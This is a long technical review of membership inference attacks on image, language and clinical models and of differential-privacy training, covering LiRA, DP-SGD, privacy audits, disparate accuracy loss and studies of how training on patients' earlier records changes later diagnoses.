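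Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the low-loss attack found essentially no members of the CIFAR-10 training set, while LiRA found 8.4%. For CIFAR-100, which has more classes and fewer images of each, LiRA found 27.6%. A model's gap between training and test accuracy is a poor guide to this risk, because some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in how many members the attack could find.

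A strict limit on false positives matters most when members are a small part of the population. In the worked example, with a prior of 1%, a patient flagged at the halfway cut-off of 2.5 has only a 12% chance of being a member. Raising the cut-off to 4.09 lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1%. At that cut-off, the test detects the record in only 46% of the models trained on it, but a flagged patient has an 82% chance of being a member.

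Even a low false-positive rate can mislead if it is an average over many records. Suppose a test wrongly flags 100 of 100,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1%. If all the false alarms fall on the same 200 unusual patients, the rate for each of them is 50%, and a positive result is weak evidence that the patient's record was in the training data. A claim about one person therefore needs the false-positive rate for that person's record, measured on models trained without it.

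### Attacks under more realistic conditions

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) argues that most evaluations have favoured the attacker. Researchers often attacked models that were far too confident about their training data. They also set the cut-off using the target model's own members and non-members, which a real attacker doesn't know, and assumed that half of all candidates were members.

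Jebreel and Sánchez attacked three kinds of CIFAR-10 model. They chose the cut-off using only shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Precision in the table is the share of flagged records that are members, averaged over 256 target models.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Members found | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99% | 95% |
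| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 91% | 67% |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.08% | 71% | 49% |

Stronger measures against overfitting, including more varied distortions of the training images and a heavier penalty on large weights, made the attack much weaker without making the models less accurate. The standard models' average loss was 71 times as high on test images as on training images, and the stronger measures cut this ratio to about 2.

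Even the averages in the table overstate the attacker's performance. For a few of the models in the second row, the cut-off was badly wrong and produced many false alarms. If an attacker pooled all the flagged records from these models, precision at a 1% prior would be only about 6%, and the attacker has no way to know whether a particular target is one of these cases.

The records the attack identified also varied between repetitions. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole procedure 12 times with different random seeds. They correctly flagged 4,833 training images in at least one repetition, but only 367 in all 12. Ranking the images by the gap between their "with" and "without" scores was more stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between repetitions. Even so, of the 500 highest-ranked images in one repetition, only about 330 were also in the top 500 of another.

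A developer who runs one audit and protects only the flagged patients would therefore miss others who are just as exposed. Inferences with low precision can also be harmful. If an insurer learned that a customer had a 49% chance of being in a cancer dataset, up from 1%, the customer could suffer for it whether or not the inference was right.

### Language models

Testing large language models this way is hard because each shadow model would require another very expensive training run. Most researchers have used substitutes, such as the model's loss on a text, or that loss compared with how well ordinary compression software shrinks the text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that these substitutes often barely beat guessing in controlled tests.

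Some studies reported much better results, with an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. But many of these studies took their non-members from texts published after the model's training data ended. Such texts mention newer events, people and products, so a program could separate the two groups without querying the model. A high score on such a benchmark may show only that the attack can tell old texts from new ones.

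Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, add that some supposed non-members may have been in the training data. They avoided both problems by attacking the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and can be retrained by anyone with little compute. Their best attack reached an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 pieces. However, it detects whether a whole dataset was used, so it gives little information about any single document in it.

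Hayes and colleagues tested whether the poor results came from weak attacks or from the models themselves. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each, and used LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. When the models went through their data once, with the amount of data matched to model size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Better attacks therefore help, but the signal from a text seen once is weak. When one model went through its data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

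Many individual training texts had close to a 50% chance of being identified as members, and this chance varied considerably with the random seed. Longer texts and those that came late in training were easier to detect.

The attack was often wrong even about the texts it scored highest. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts for a model with 140 million parameters, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of the candidates were members, so a top score multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. With a prior probability of 1%, a top score would raise the probability of membership to about 2.4%. Hayes and colleagues also could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 members. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a text can affect a model without the model being able to repeat it.

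Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, leaves clearer traces because the dataset is smaller, the model usually goes through it several times, and the attacker can often compare the result with the original model. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' losses word by word. The largest improvements were useless for detection because they occurred on the vocabulary of the dataset's subject, which the model had learned from many texts. The best evidence came from words that fine-tuning had made the model worse at predicting, because its predictions worsened slightly less in texts it had been trained on.

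Chen and colleagues slid short windows along each text and counted the windows where the fine-tuned model did better than the original. Across eleven datasets, the average AUC was 0.839, and the attack found 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

Results for clinical text vary widely. Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, looked only at the words the fine-tuned model found hardest to predict, and counted how often it predicted them better than the original model did. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested Llemr, an existing model that answers questions about hospital records. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%. It omits two attacks by Nemecek, Yun and colleagues that used only the words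 Llemr found hardest, because those attacks did not compare Llemr with the original model.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Attack based on loss alone | Attack comparing hard words with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, clinical notes | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, synthetic clinical notes | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| Llemr, questions about hospital records | 1.5% | not tested |

In the loss column, the same simple method found from 1.5% to 31.5% of members, so better attacks can't fully explain the differences between models. Llemr appears safer than the others, with an AUC of 0.54, but Nemecek and colleagues did not train shadow models, so a stronger attack might find more members. Reworded questions worked about as well on Llemr as the originals, which suggests that an attacker may not need a record's exact wording. A hospital can't infer its own model's risk from these figures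 and would have to test the model.

### Can a test prove that a model was trained on a text?

Writers and publishers who suspect that a company trained a model on their work want evidence that would convince a court. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024) that the usual tests cannot provide it. A positive result is convincing only if it would be unlikely for a model that was not trained on the text. Estimating that probability would require models trained in the same way without the text, which only the developer could produce.

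Outsiders therefore measure false positives on texts they believe the model has not seen. A novelist might use chapters written after the model's release, but these differ from the published novel in date and subject, and nobody has quoted or reviewed them online. The model might predict the published novel better because it was trained on reviews that quote it at length, even if it was never trained on the novel itself. A false-positive rate measured on the new chapters would not account for this.

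One solution is to plan the test in advance, using random marker texts. Before publishing a page, the author generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, picks one at random to put on the page, and keeps the rest secret. Later, the author ranks all 1,000 by how well the model predicts them. If the page was not in the training data, the published string has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, whatever the model and however it was trained, because the author chose that string at random.

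Testing many pages helps make up for the weak signal from texts seen only once. Suppose an author prepares two markers for each of 100 pages and publishes one of each pair. If the model was not trained on the pages, the published marker should score higher in about 50 pairs. If it was trained on them and the published marker scores higher 65% of the time (an AUC of 0.65), the expected number is 65. A model that was not trained on the pages would reach 65 or more about 0.2% of the time, so this result would be good evidence that the developer had used some of the pages, though it would not show which ones.

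Markers can't help with material that was published without them, and a developer's filters may remove random strings along with other junk. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr also accept another kind of proof, in which the model reproduces a passage too long and distinctive to have arisen by chance. Neither method would help most patients, because their records contain no markers and a classifier that outputs only a diagnosis can't reproduce a passage. For these patients, the hospital or vendor has to provide a valid false-positive rate, since it can retrain the model without a given record.

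### What a positive result says about another patient's diagnosis

A record can be easy to detect without affecting anyone else's result. The randomly labelled images that Carlini and colleagues added were the easiest to detect, but a model could learn nothing useful from them about other images. Similarly, a model may memorize the record of a patient whose condition no later patient shares, and an attacker may be able to find that record, but no later patient's diagnosis depends on it. In the text experiments by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, the most strongly memorized documents also had little influence on other texts.

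A record with a strong influence on another patient's prediction, however, is always exposed to some degree. In the invented rare-tumour case, the second patient's diagnosis is correct in 92% of models trained with the first patient's record and 10% of models trained without it. An attacker could query the model with the second patient's photograph and treat a correct diagnosis as a sign that the first patient's record was used. The likelihood ratio is 9.2, so a correct diagnosis raises an even prior to 90%. The attacker would not need the first patient's photograph, only one of a similar tumour. Azize and Basu calculated a similar effect for published averages, where an attacker can detect a person using data that only resembles theirs.

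A clinic that wants to know whether the first patient's record determined the second patient's diagnosis should therefore run the comparison on the second patient's photograph. A positive membership test on the first patient's photograph would only confirm that the record was in the training data, which the clinic already knows from its files. A negative result would not rule this out, because tests with few false positives miss most members. LiRA, for example, missed more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Differential privacy gives firmer protection because it limits the likelihood ratio for every record, including those that no attack has detected.

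## Training methods that limit the effect of any one example

A developer can limit the influence of every training record by training the model with differential privacy. The developer doesn't have to know which records are decisive, and the limit also covers records that no attack or influence estimate would find. This lowers accuracy, especially on rare cases, because the model can't depend much on any single record. For example, if the training data contains only one photograph of a rare tumour, the model can't learn to recognise the tumour from it.

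### A limit on every record's influence

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *d* and *d*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) notes that further processing can't weaken the guarantee, so the same limit applies to anything computed from the finished model, such as a diagnosis or the result of an attack.

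Influence is a difference between two such probabilities, so the definition limits it. Suppose models trained without the first patient's record diagnose the second patient correctly with probability 0.10. With ε at 1 and δ near zero, adding the record can raise this to at most 0.10 × 2.72, or about 0.27. The definition also limits membership inference. According to *That which we call private* (2019), an attack's detection rate is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At the same ε and δ, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate finds at most about 2.7% of members.

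At ε = 8 the same multiplication gives 298, which sets no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Applying the definition to the wrong diagnosis gives a second limit. Its probability can fall from 0.90 to no less than 0.90/2,981, so the probability of a correct diagnosis can rise to at most 99.97%. The table uses the lower of the two limits and treats δ as zero. Its last column gives the largest influence possible from any starting probability, (*e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1)/(*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 1).

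| ε | Highest probability with the record, if 0.10 without it | Most members found at 1% false positives | Largest possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 99.97% | 0.9993 |

The influence of 0.82 in the invented example is impossible at ε = 2 but possible at ε = 4. Published guarantees are sometimes far weaker than either. *HIV-PrivFed* describes models of HIV risk with a target ε of about 1 to 8, but the values achieved for the least protected data source ranged from 22 to 224. Guarantees that weak rule out essentially nothing. An attack may still fail when ε is large, but the proof doesn't rule out its success.

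### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method is a modified form of gradient descent, usually called DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length *C* to that length. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise, and divide by the batch size.
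5. Update the weights, and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

If *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of record *i*, *L* the batch size and σ the noise level, steps 3 and 4 give

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

In one of Abadi and colleagues' examples, each batch contains 1% of the data, σ is 4 and training takes 10,000 steps. A given record takes part in about 100 steps. Even if it pushed the weights in the same direction each time, it would move them by at most 100*C* in total. The noise in that direction accumulates to a standard deviation of 400*C* (4*C* times the square root of 10,000). One patient's record can therefore shift the result by at most a quarter of a standard deviation, while ten similar records could shift it by 2.5 and a thousand records of typical moles by 250. A private model can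 therefore learn common patterns while noise hides each individual record.

The privacy guarantee also depends on the method used to add up the privacy loss. With δ at 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues' method gives this training run an ε of 1.26, whereas an older method gives 9.34. The model and the noise are the same in both cases, and the lower ε comes only from a better proof.

### What counts as one unit

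A guarantee covers one privacy unit, which may be smaller than a person. If the unit is a record and a patient has ten photographs in the data, removing the patient means removing ten records, so the factor *e*<sup>ε</sup> applies ten times. An ε of 1 per record becomes 10 for the patient, and the permitted factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. A hospital can make the patient the unit by clipping the combined gradient of all the patient's records. This usually lowers accuracy, because each patient can then contribute no more than one record could before.

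*VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report from Google on a language model of the same name, shows why the choice of unit matters. The model has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit, so ε could be as high as 14 for a passage with seven copies. In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact found in only one sequence but can learn a fact found in many. A patient whose illness appeared in fifty news articles would get little protection. Sinha and McKenna recommend using the person as the unit where data clearly belong to individual users.

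### Why measured leakage is often lower

Attacks on private models often find less leakage than the guarantee allows, partly because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training method, has the model's weights and may even control all the other training data. Most real attackers can only query the finished model.

A single pair of ε and δ is also a crude summary of privacy. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pair describes one point on a curve, so two training procedures with the same pair can protect people very differently. In the training run above, an ε of 1.26 would allow an attack with 1% false positives to find about 3.5% of members. But if one record shifts a bell curve by at most a quarter of a standard deviation, the best such attack finds about 1.9%.

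Kaiser and colleagues also found a weakness in systems that let each person choose an ε. One such method samples records less often when their owners choose a smaller ε, and keeps the batch size constant by sampling everyone else's more often. Each person's formal guarantee still holds, but their actual risk depends on other people's choices. Attackers who exploited this made 62% of the targeted people easier to identify as members of the training set.

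Low average leakage can also hide differences between groups. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each training example. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. This is probably because examples that are easy to classify soon have gradients well below the clipping limit. The record of a rare tumour would probably keep a large gradient and use more of its privacy budget.

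Privacy audits test a guarantee from the other side. The auditor inserts a specially made record, trains many models with and without it, and counts how often an attack tells them apart. *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that this gives a lower bound on the real ε. If FPR and FNR are the attack's false-positive and false-negative rates, the formula in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) is

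$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

Suppose the attack wrongly flags 5% of models trained without the record and misses 40% of those trained with it. The real ε is then at least ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. If the developer had promised an ε of 1, the software or the proof must contain a mistake. A low result doesn't confirm the promise, because another record or a better attack might show a higher ε. The number of models also limits what an audit can show. If the attack made no errors on 1,000 models of each kind, its true error rates could still be about 0.3%, so the audit could not establish an ε above about 6.

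### Who loses accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that private training reduces accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. For example, a gender classifier was already less accurate for black faces than for white faces, and private training widened the gap. They attribute this to clipping and noise. Unusual examples that the model fits badly produce large gradients, so clipping removes much of what the model could have learned from them, and there are few similar records to outweigh the noise.

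*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment in which differentially private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on the underrepresented one. But on two other datasets, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. The difference also depends on the model and on how complex each group's data are.

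Feldman calculated how the loss of accuracy depends on the size of a group, using a problem with ten classes and 5,000 kinds of case whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. He limited memorization to 0.5, which reduces accuracy as much as an ε of about 1.8 does. The limit added about 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points with 10,000. If two groups were equally varied but one had a fifth as many records, the smaller group would lose more than twice as much accuracy.

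More recent work has found the same pattern at weaker privacy levels. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, proved for a simple two-layer network that the noise added for privacy harms the learning of unusual details more than the learning of features shared by a whole class. They also trained private networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. These networks were clearly less accurate on the images that added most to the variation within their class, whereas networks trained without privacy did about equally well on all images.

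In medicine, the average loss of accuracy from differential privacy varies widely. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found that performance often stayed acceptable at an ε of about 10 but fell substantially near 1. For a classifier of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69% without privacy to 61% at ε = 10 and about 43% at ε = 3. For a brain-scan classifier, it was about 90% both without privacy and at ε = 10, and 81.6% at ε = 1. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* cites a breast-cancer system that lost no accuracy at an ε of about 1.9, but its data were balanced. Only five of the 74 studies examined differences between groups, defined by age, sex or race. Such comparisons would not show how accurate a model is on a type of tumour that appears only once in its training data.

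### Private language models

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters, and Google trained it on batches of about 518,000 sequences because larger batches help outweigh the noise. The table gives its scores on three standard tests, alongside those of Gemma 3 (a non-private model of the same size) and the larger GPT-2 from 2019.

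| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna estimate that private models are about five years behind ordinary ones. The largest proportional loss is in recalling facts, which fits the theory, although Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods. But Google found no memorization when it tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately.

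A private model that hasn't learned a fact may state a false one instead of declining to answer. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each statement against the original article. On science topics, 39.5% of statements from VaultGemma, a private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. An older GPT-2 model scored 39.1%, although its training ended before the original articles existed. Gemma 2, twice VaultGemma's size but trained on the same mixture of data, scored 50.3%.

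Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a model trained with differential privacy must encounter a fact to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. In a dataset this small, even frequent facts had little chance of outweighing the noise, so the thresholds probably don't apply to a model like VaultGemma.

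### Can privacy and the long tail be reconciled?

Feldman's theorem implies that a model must memorize many singletons to reach the best possible accuracy, and strong differential privacy prevents this. If ten labels are equally likely, a private model can fit a singleton with probability at most 0.1 × *e*<sup>ε</sup> + δ, which is about 27% when ε = 1 and δ is negligible. In Feldman's main example, a model that memorizes nothing loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, and a private model with ε = 1 must lose about 6.

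Above an ε of about 2.3, this bound no longer implies any loss of accuracy on singletons. Experiments at ε = 8 and 10 still show large losses on some tasks, so better training methods might recover part of that accuracy. At ε = 1, no method can avoid the loss if the labels are unpredictable.

**More data** helps when it includes more patients of the same kind. The noise added at each training step does not grow with the number of records, so a private model may learn from ten patients what it could not learn from one. But a larger dataset also brings new patients who are the only one of their kind, and the conflict remains for them.

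**Pretraining on public data** helps when it makes a rare case's label predictable, because the model then has less to learn from the private data. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of earlier knowledge when they fine-tuned a pretrained model privately. However, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't protect a patient whose rare tumour appears in a public photograph used for pretraining. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, since it may already have memorized personal details during pretraining.

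A **larger privacy unit**, such as a patient rather than a single photograph, makes the guarantee more meaningful but can reduce how much the model learns. If each patient is a unit, the model can still learn what many patients have in common. But if one patient supplied all ten photographs of a tumour, the photographs count as one unit, and the model can learn less from them than if each were its own unit.

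Feldman suggests another option, which is to use a weaker privacy guarantee for groups that would otherwise lose too much accuracy. In a clinic, this would give the least privacy to patients with rare conditions, who are often the easiest to identify. They might accept less privacy in exchange for better diagnoses, but the developer should not make that choice for them.

### Measures without a formal guarantee

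**Removing duplicates** makes a model less likely to repeat a text word for word, but it can increase the model's dependence on one record. If a developer deletes one of two near-duplicate photographs, the other becomes the only example of its kind. Removing duplicates is still useful before private training because it stops one document from counting as several units.

**Regularization** penalizes complexity, so a model fits an unusual record only if the improvement outweighs the penalty. It can reduce leakage without lowering average accuracy, as Jebreel and Sánchez found when they tested stronger measures against overfitting. But it doesn't limit the effect of any particular patient's record, and the model may still memorize the record of a rare tumour.

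**Averaging several models** can make a prediction depend more on one record. In the invented example, about 62% of models trained on bootstrap samples diagnose the second patient correctly, compared with 10% if the first patient's record is missing. A majority vote of 101 such models would be right about 99% of the time with the record and almost never without it. Because the vote removes random disagreement, the record's influence rises from 0.82 to about 0.99.

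A developer can instead divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and have the models vote on each prediction, so that a record can change only one vote. PATE adds noise to these votes to provide differential privacy. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey of privacy and fairness research, cites evidence that PATE's loss of accuracy is less unequal than DP-SGD's at similar privacy levels. PATE still can't learn a rare tumour from a single record, because the one model trained on that record would be outvoted.

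**Collecting more rare cases** reduces dependence on one record and improves accuracy. A second, independent patient with the tumour can also reveal a wrong diagnosis in the first patient's record. But such patients are hard to find. If the tumour occurs in one of every 50,000 cases, a hospital would need about 500,000 cases to expect ten examples, so it would usually have to pool data with other hospitals.

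**Machine unlearning** tries to remove a record's effect after training. The most reliable way is to retrain without the record, but this may be too expensive for a large model. Faster methods adjust the trained weights, but those based on influence functions underestimate a dominant record's effect and can leave most of that effect in place. Unlearning also protects only people who ask for it, and if it works, the second patient loses the correct diagnosis.

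**A searchable store** can hold rare cases that the developer leaves out of the training data. For each new patient, the system searches the store and passes the closest cases to the model. A doctor can then see which earlier record the system used and check the diagnosis in it. The clinic can measure how much the prediction depends on that record by hiding it and running the same model again, without retraining. If the patient in that record withdraws consent, deleting it from the store removes its effect on later predictions, as long as no copy was in the training data.

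The second patient's diagnosis would still depend on one earlier patient, and the search has to find the right record. The store also creates a privacy risk, because the system's answers can reveal what the records contain. The hospital can restrict who sees them, but a formal privacy guarantee is harder to provide. Ramesh and colleagues note that such guarantees are difficult to maintain over many queries, and they leave private retrieval to future work.

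## Studies of medical models and individual patients

A model trained on hospital data can look private on average and still expose particular patients. Training on a patient's old records can also change the model's predictions when that patient comes back. The evidence comes from two 2026 studies that trained hundreds of models on real patient records. An earlier study tested whether a single model that generates medical histories had memorized patients or was inferring their conditions from the prompt.

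### Measuring exposure patient by patient

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, audited models trained on seven clinical datasets. Two contain chest X-rays, and the others contain mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so 100 models had trained on any given record and 100 had not.

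They then applied the likelihood-ratio test to every record separately. A record's score is its AUC, here the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. If the converted confidence scores follow bell curves, this is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{with}}-\mu_{\text{without}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{with}}+\sigma^2_{\text{without}}}}\right)$$

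where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The invented photograph of the rare tumour, with centres at 4 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, would have an AUC of 0.98.

A patient's score is the highest score of any of their records, because detecting one record is enough to show that the patient's data were used. This assumes that the attacker holds the most revealing record. Taking the highest of many estimates also inflates the score slightly. The women in the mammogram dataset had about 19 images each, and each estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. Chance alone could therefore give a woman with no real exposure a score of about 0.58, but not 0.95.

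In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable to the attack, although it did little better than guessing across all records combined. The group's size depended heavily on the model. The table shows the share of skin photographs on which the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95, a level Knolle and colleagues call near-perfect.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Near-perfect attacks |
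|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same transformer design | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity, but the largest increase, a hundredfold, is between two versions of one transformer that received images of different sizes. They also trained every model with the settings they had chosen for the smallest one, and Jebreel and Sánchez found that better settings can greatly reduce leakage. So the last row doesn't mean that every large medical model exposes a tenth of the patients in its training data.

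On the skin photographs, the larger models were also more accurate, as Feldman's theory would suggest. On one set of chest X-rays, exposure again grew with model size, but the transformers were less accurate than the convolutional networks, so the extra risk to patients brought no gain in accuracy.

The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so each photograph counts as a separate patient. This may hide some of the risk to patients. In early experiments on other data, Knolle and colleagues randomly split the data by record instead of by patient. They underestimated the risk to people with several similar records, because a model trained without one of a patient's records had often trained on another much like it.

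### The most exposed groups

Knolle and colleagues compared the most detectable 1% of records with the whole dataset to find out which patients were most at risk. In the emergency records, patients insured through Medicaid were 126% more common in this top 1% than in the data overall, Black patients were 31% more common, and cancer patients were 18% more common. Among the mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were 1,179% more common in the top 1%, and images of extremely dense breasts were 755% more common. The mammogram models were trained to predict only breast density, so their labels did not include the suspicious findings.

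These percentages compare groups and don't give any one person's risk. They imply that about 2.3% of the Medicaid records and 13% of the suspicious mammograms were in the top 1%. Most of the groups with large excesses made up less than a fifth of their dataset, but a group's size correlated only weakly to moderately with its excess, so rarity explains at most part of the pattern.

### How practical the attack is

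An attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's record and computers running models of similar data, according to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich. The copy can be incomplete. Some emergency patients still had high scores when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, as did some heart patients when the attacker had just one of the twelve ECG signals.

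Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models with a newer method that needs only one comparison model, which they downloaded. The AUC was 0.61 for one model and 0.65 for the other. But all the members came from one hospital and all the non-members from another. A model may be more confident about X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, even those it wasn't trained on, so part of the attack's success may come from telling the hospitals apart.

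### When a patient returns

*Memorisation bias in medical AI*, by several of the same researchers, tests for a harm that can occur without an attacker. They divided patients' records by date, trained models on the earlier ones and tested them on the later ones. They used four datasets (two of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency records) and again trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients. For each patient, they compared the predictions of 100 models trained on that person's earlier records with those of 100 models trained without them.

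As in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, differences in the other patients' data average out, so a consistent difference between the two groups of models must come from the patient's own earlier records. When the researchers grouped the models at random instead, they found no significant differences for any record.

The emergency records allowed a comparison of three types of model. A record counts as affected if the two groups' predictions differed significantly.

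| | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network for tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other patients (AUC) | 0.834 | 0.825 | 0.834 |
| Earlier records affected | 93.53% | 0.77% | 3.61% |
| Later records affected | 2.25% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Largest change in a later prediction | 16.7 points | 1.2 points | 10.2 points |

The random forest affected 1,469 of the 65,402 later records and the neural network only 83, although the two were equally accurate. On these data, a developer could have avoided most of the effect by choosing the network. The counts include changes too small to matter to a patient, because 200 models are enough to detect a small shift if it is consistent. But the random forest also had the largest single change, so its high count doesn't come only from small shifts.

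Across the four datasets, most changes were small, but in some cases the average predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points. *Memorisation Bias*, an earlier study by Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2025), found the same kind of effect in chest X-rays and retinal scans. For the retinal scans, the number of affected patients rose substantially as the models grew from 1.5 million to 80 million parameters.

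The effect can last for decades. The largest dataset contains about 10.5 million ECGs, some from the 1980s, and predictions still changed significantly for some ECGs recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. Effects generally became rarer and weaker with time. Few patients had such long follow-up, so the study does not show how often the effect lasts this long.

### New conditions and unchanged patients

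The change matters most when it moves a prediction towards the patient's earlier state of health. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* illustrates this with an invented patient, Alice, who has three normal ECGs in the training data and later has a heart attack. A model trained on her old ECGs gives the heart attack a lower probability than a model trained without them. The old ECGs therefore have a negative influence on the correct diagnosis, which the model may miss.

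The researchers tested for this by simulating the models' use on returning patients. They set a decision threshold for each condition using other patients' data, then counted right and wrong decisions. When patients returned with a condition absent from their earlier records, models trained on those records had significantly lower sensitivity, meaning they missed more true cases. When patients' health had not changed, the same models had higher sensitivity and raised fewer false alarms.

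An ordinary accuracy test could therefore miss the harm. Suppose that, of 1,000 returning patients, 950 are unchanged and 50 have a new condition. Training the model on their old records raises its accuracy from 90% to 92% for the unchanged patients and lowers it from 80% to 70% for those with a new condition. Overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 90.9%, but the model misses five more new conditions.

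The real number of missed diagnoses in the simulation was modest, and several features of the study make it a poor guide to how often they would occur in a clinic:

- The researchers chose each patient's dividing date so that the later records would contain new conditions, which are rare in routine data.
- They measured changes in sensitivity only on later records that already showed a significant effect, so the drop does not apply to returning patients in general.
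- No doctor reviewed the predictions. A doctor might have caught some of the errors, or might have trusted the model and repeated them.

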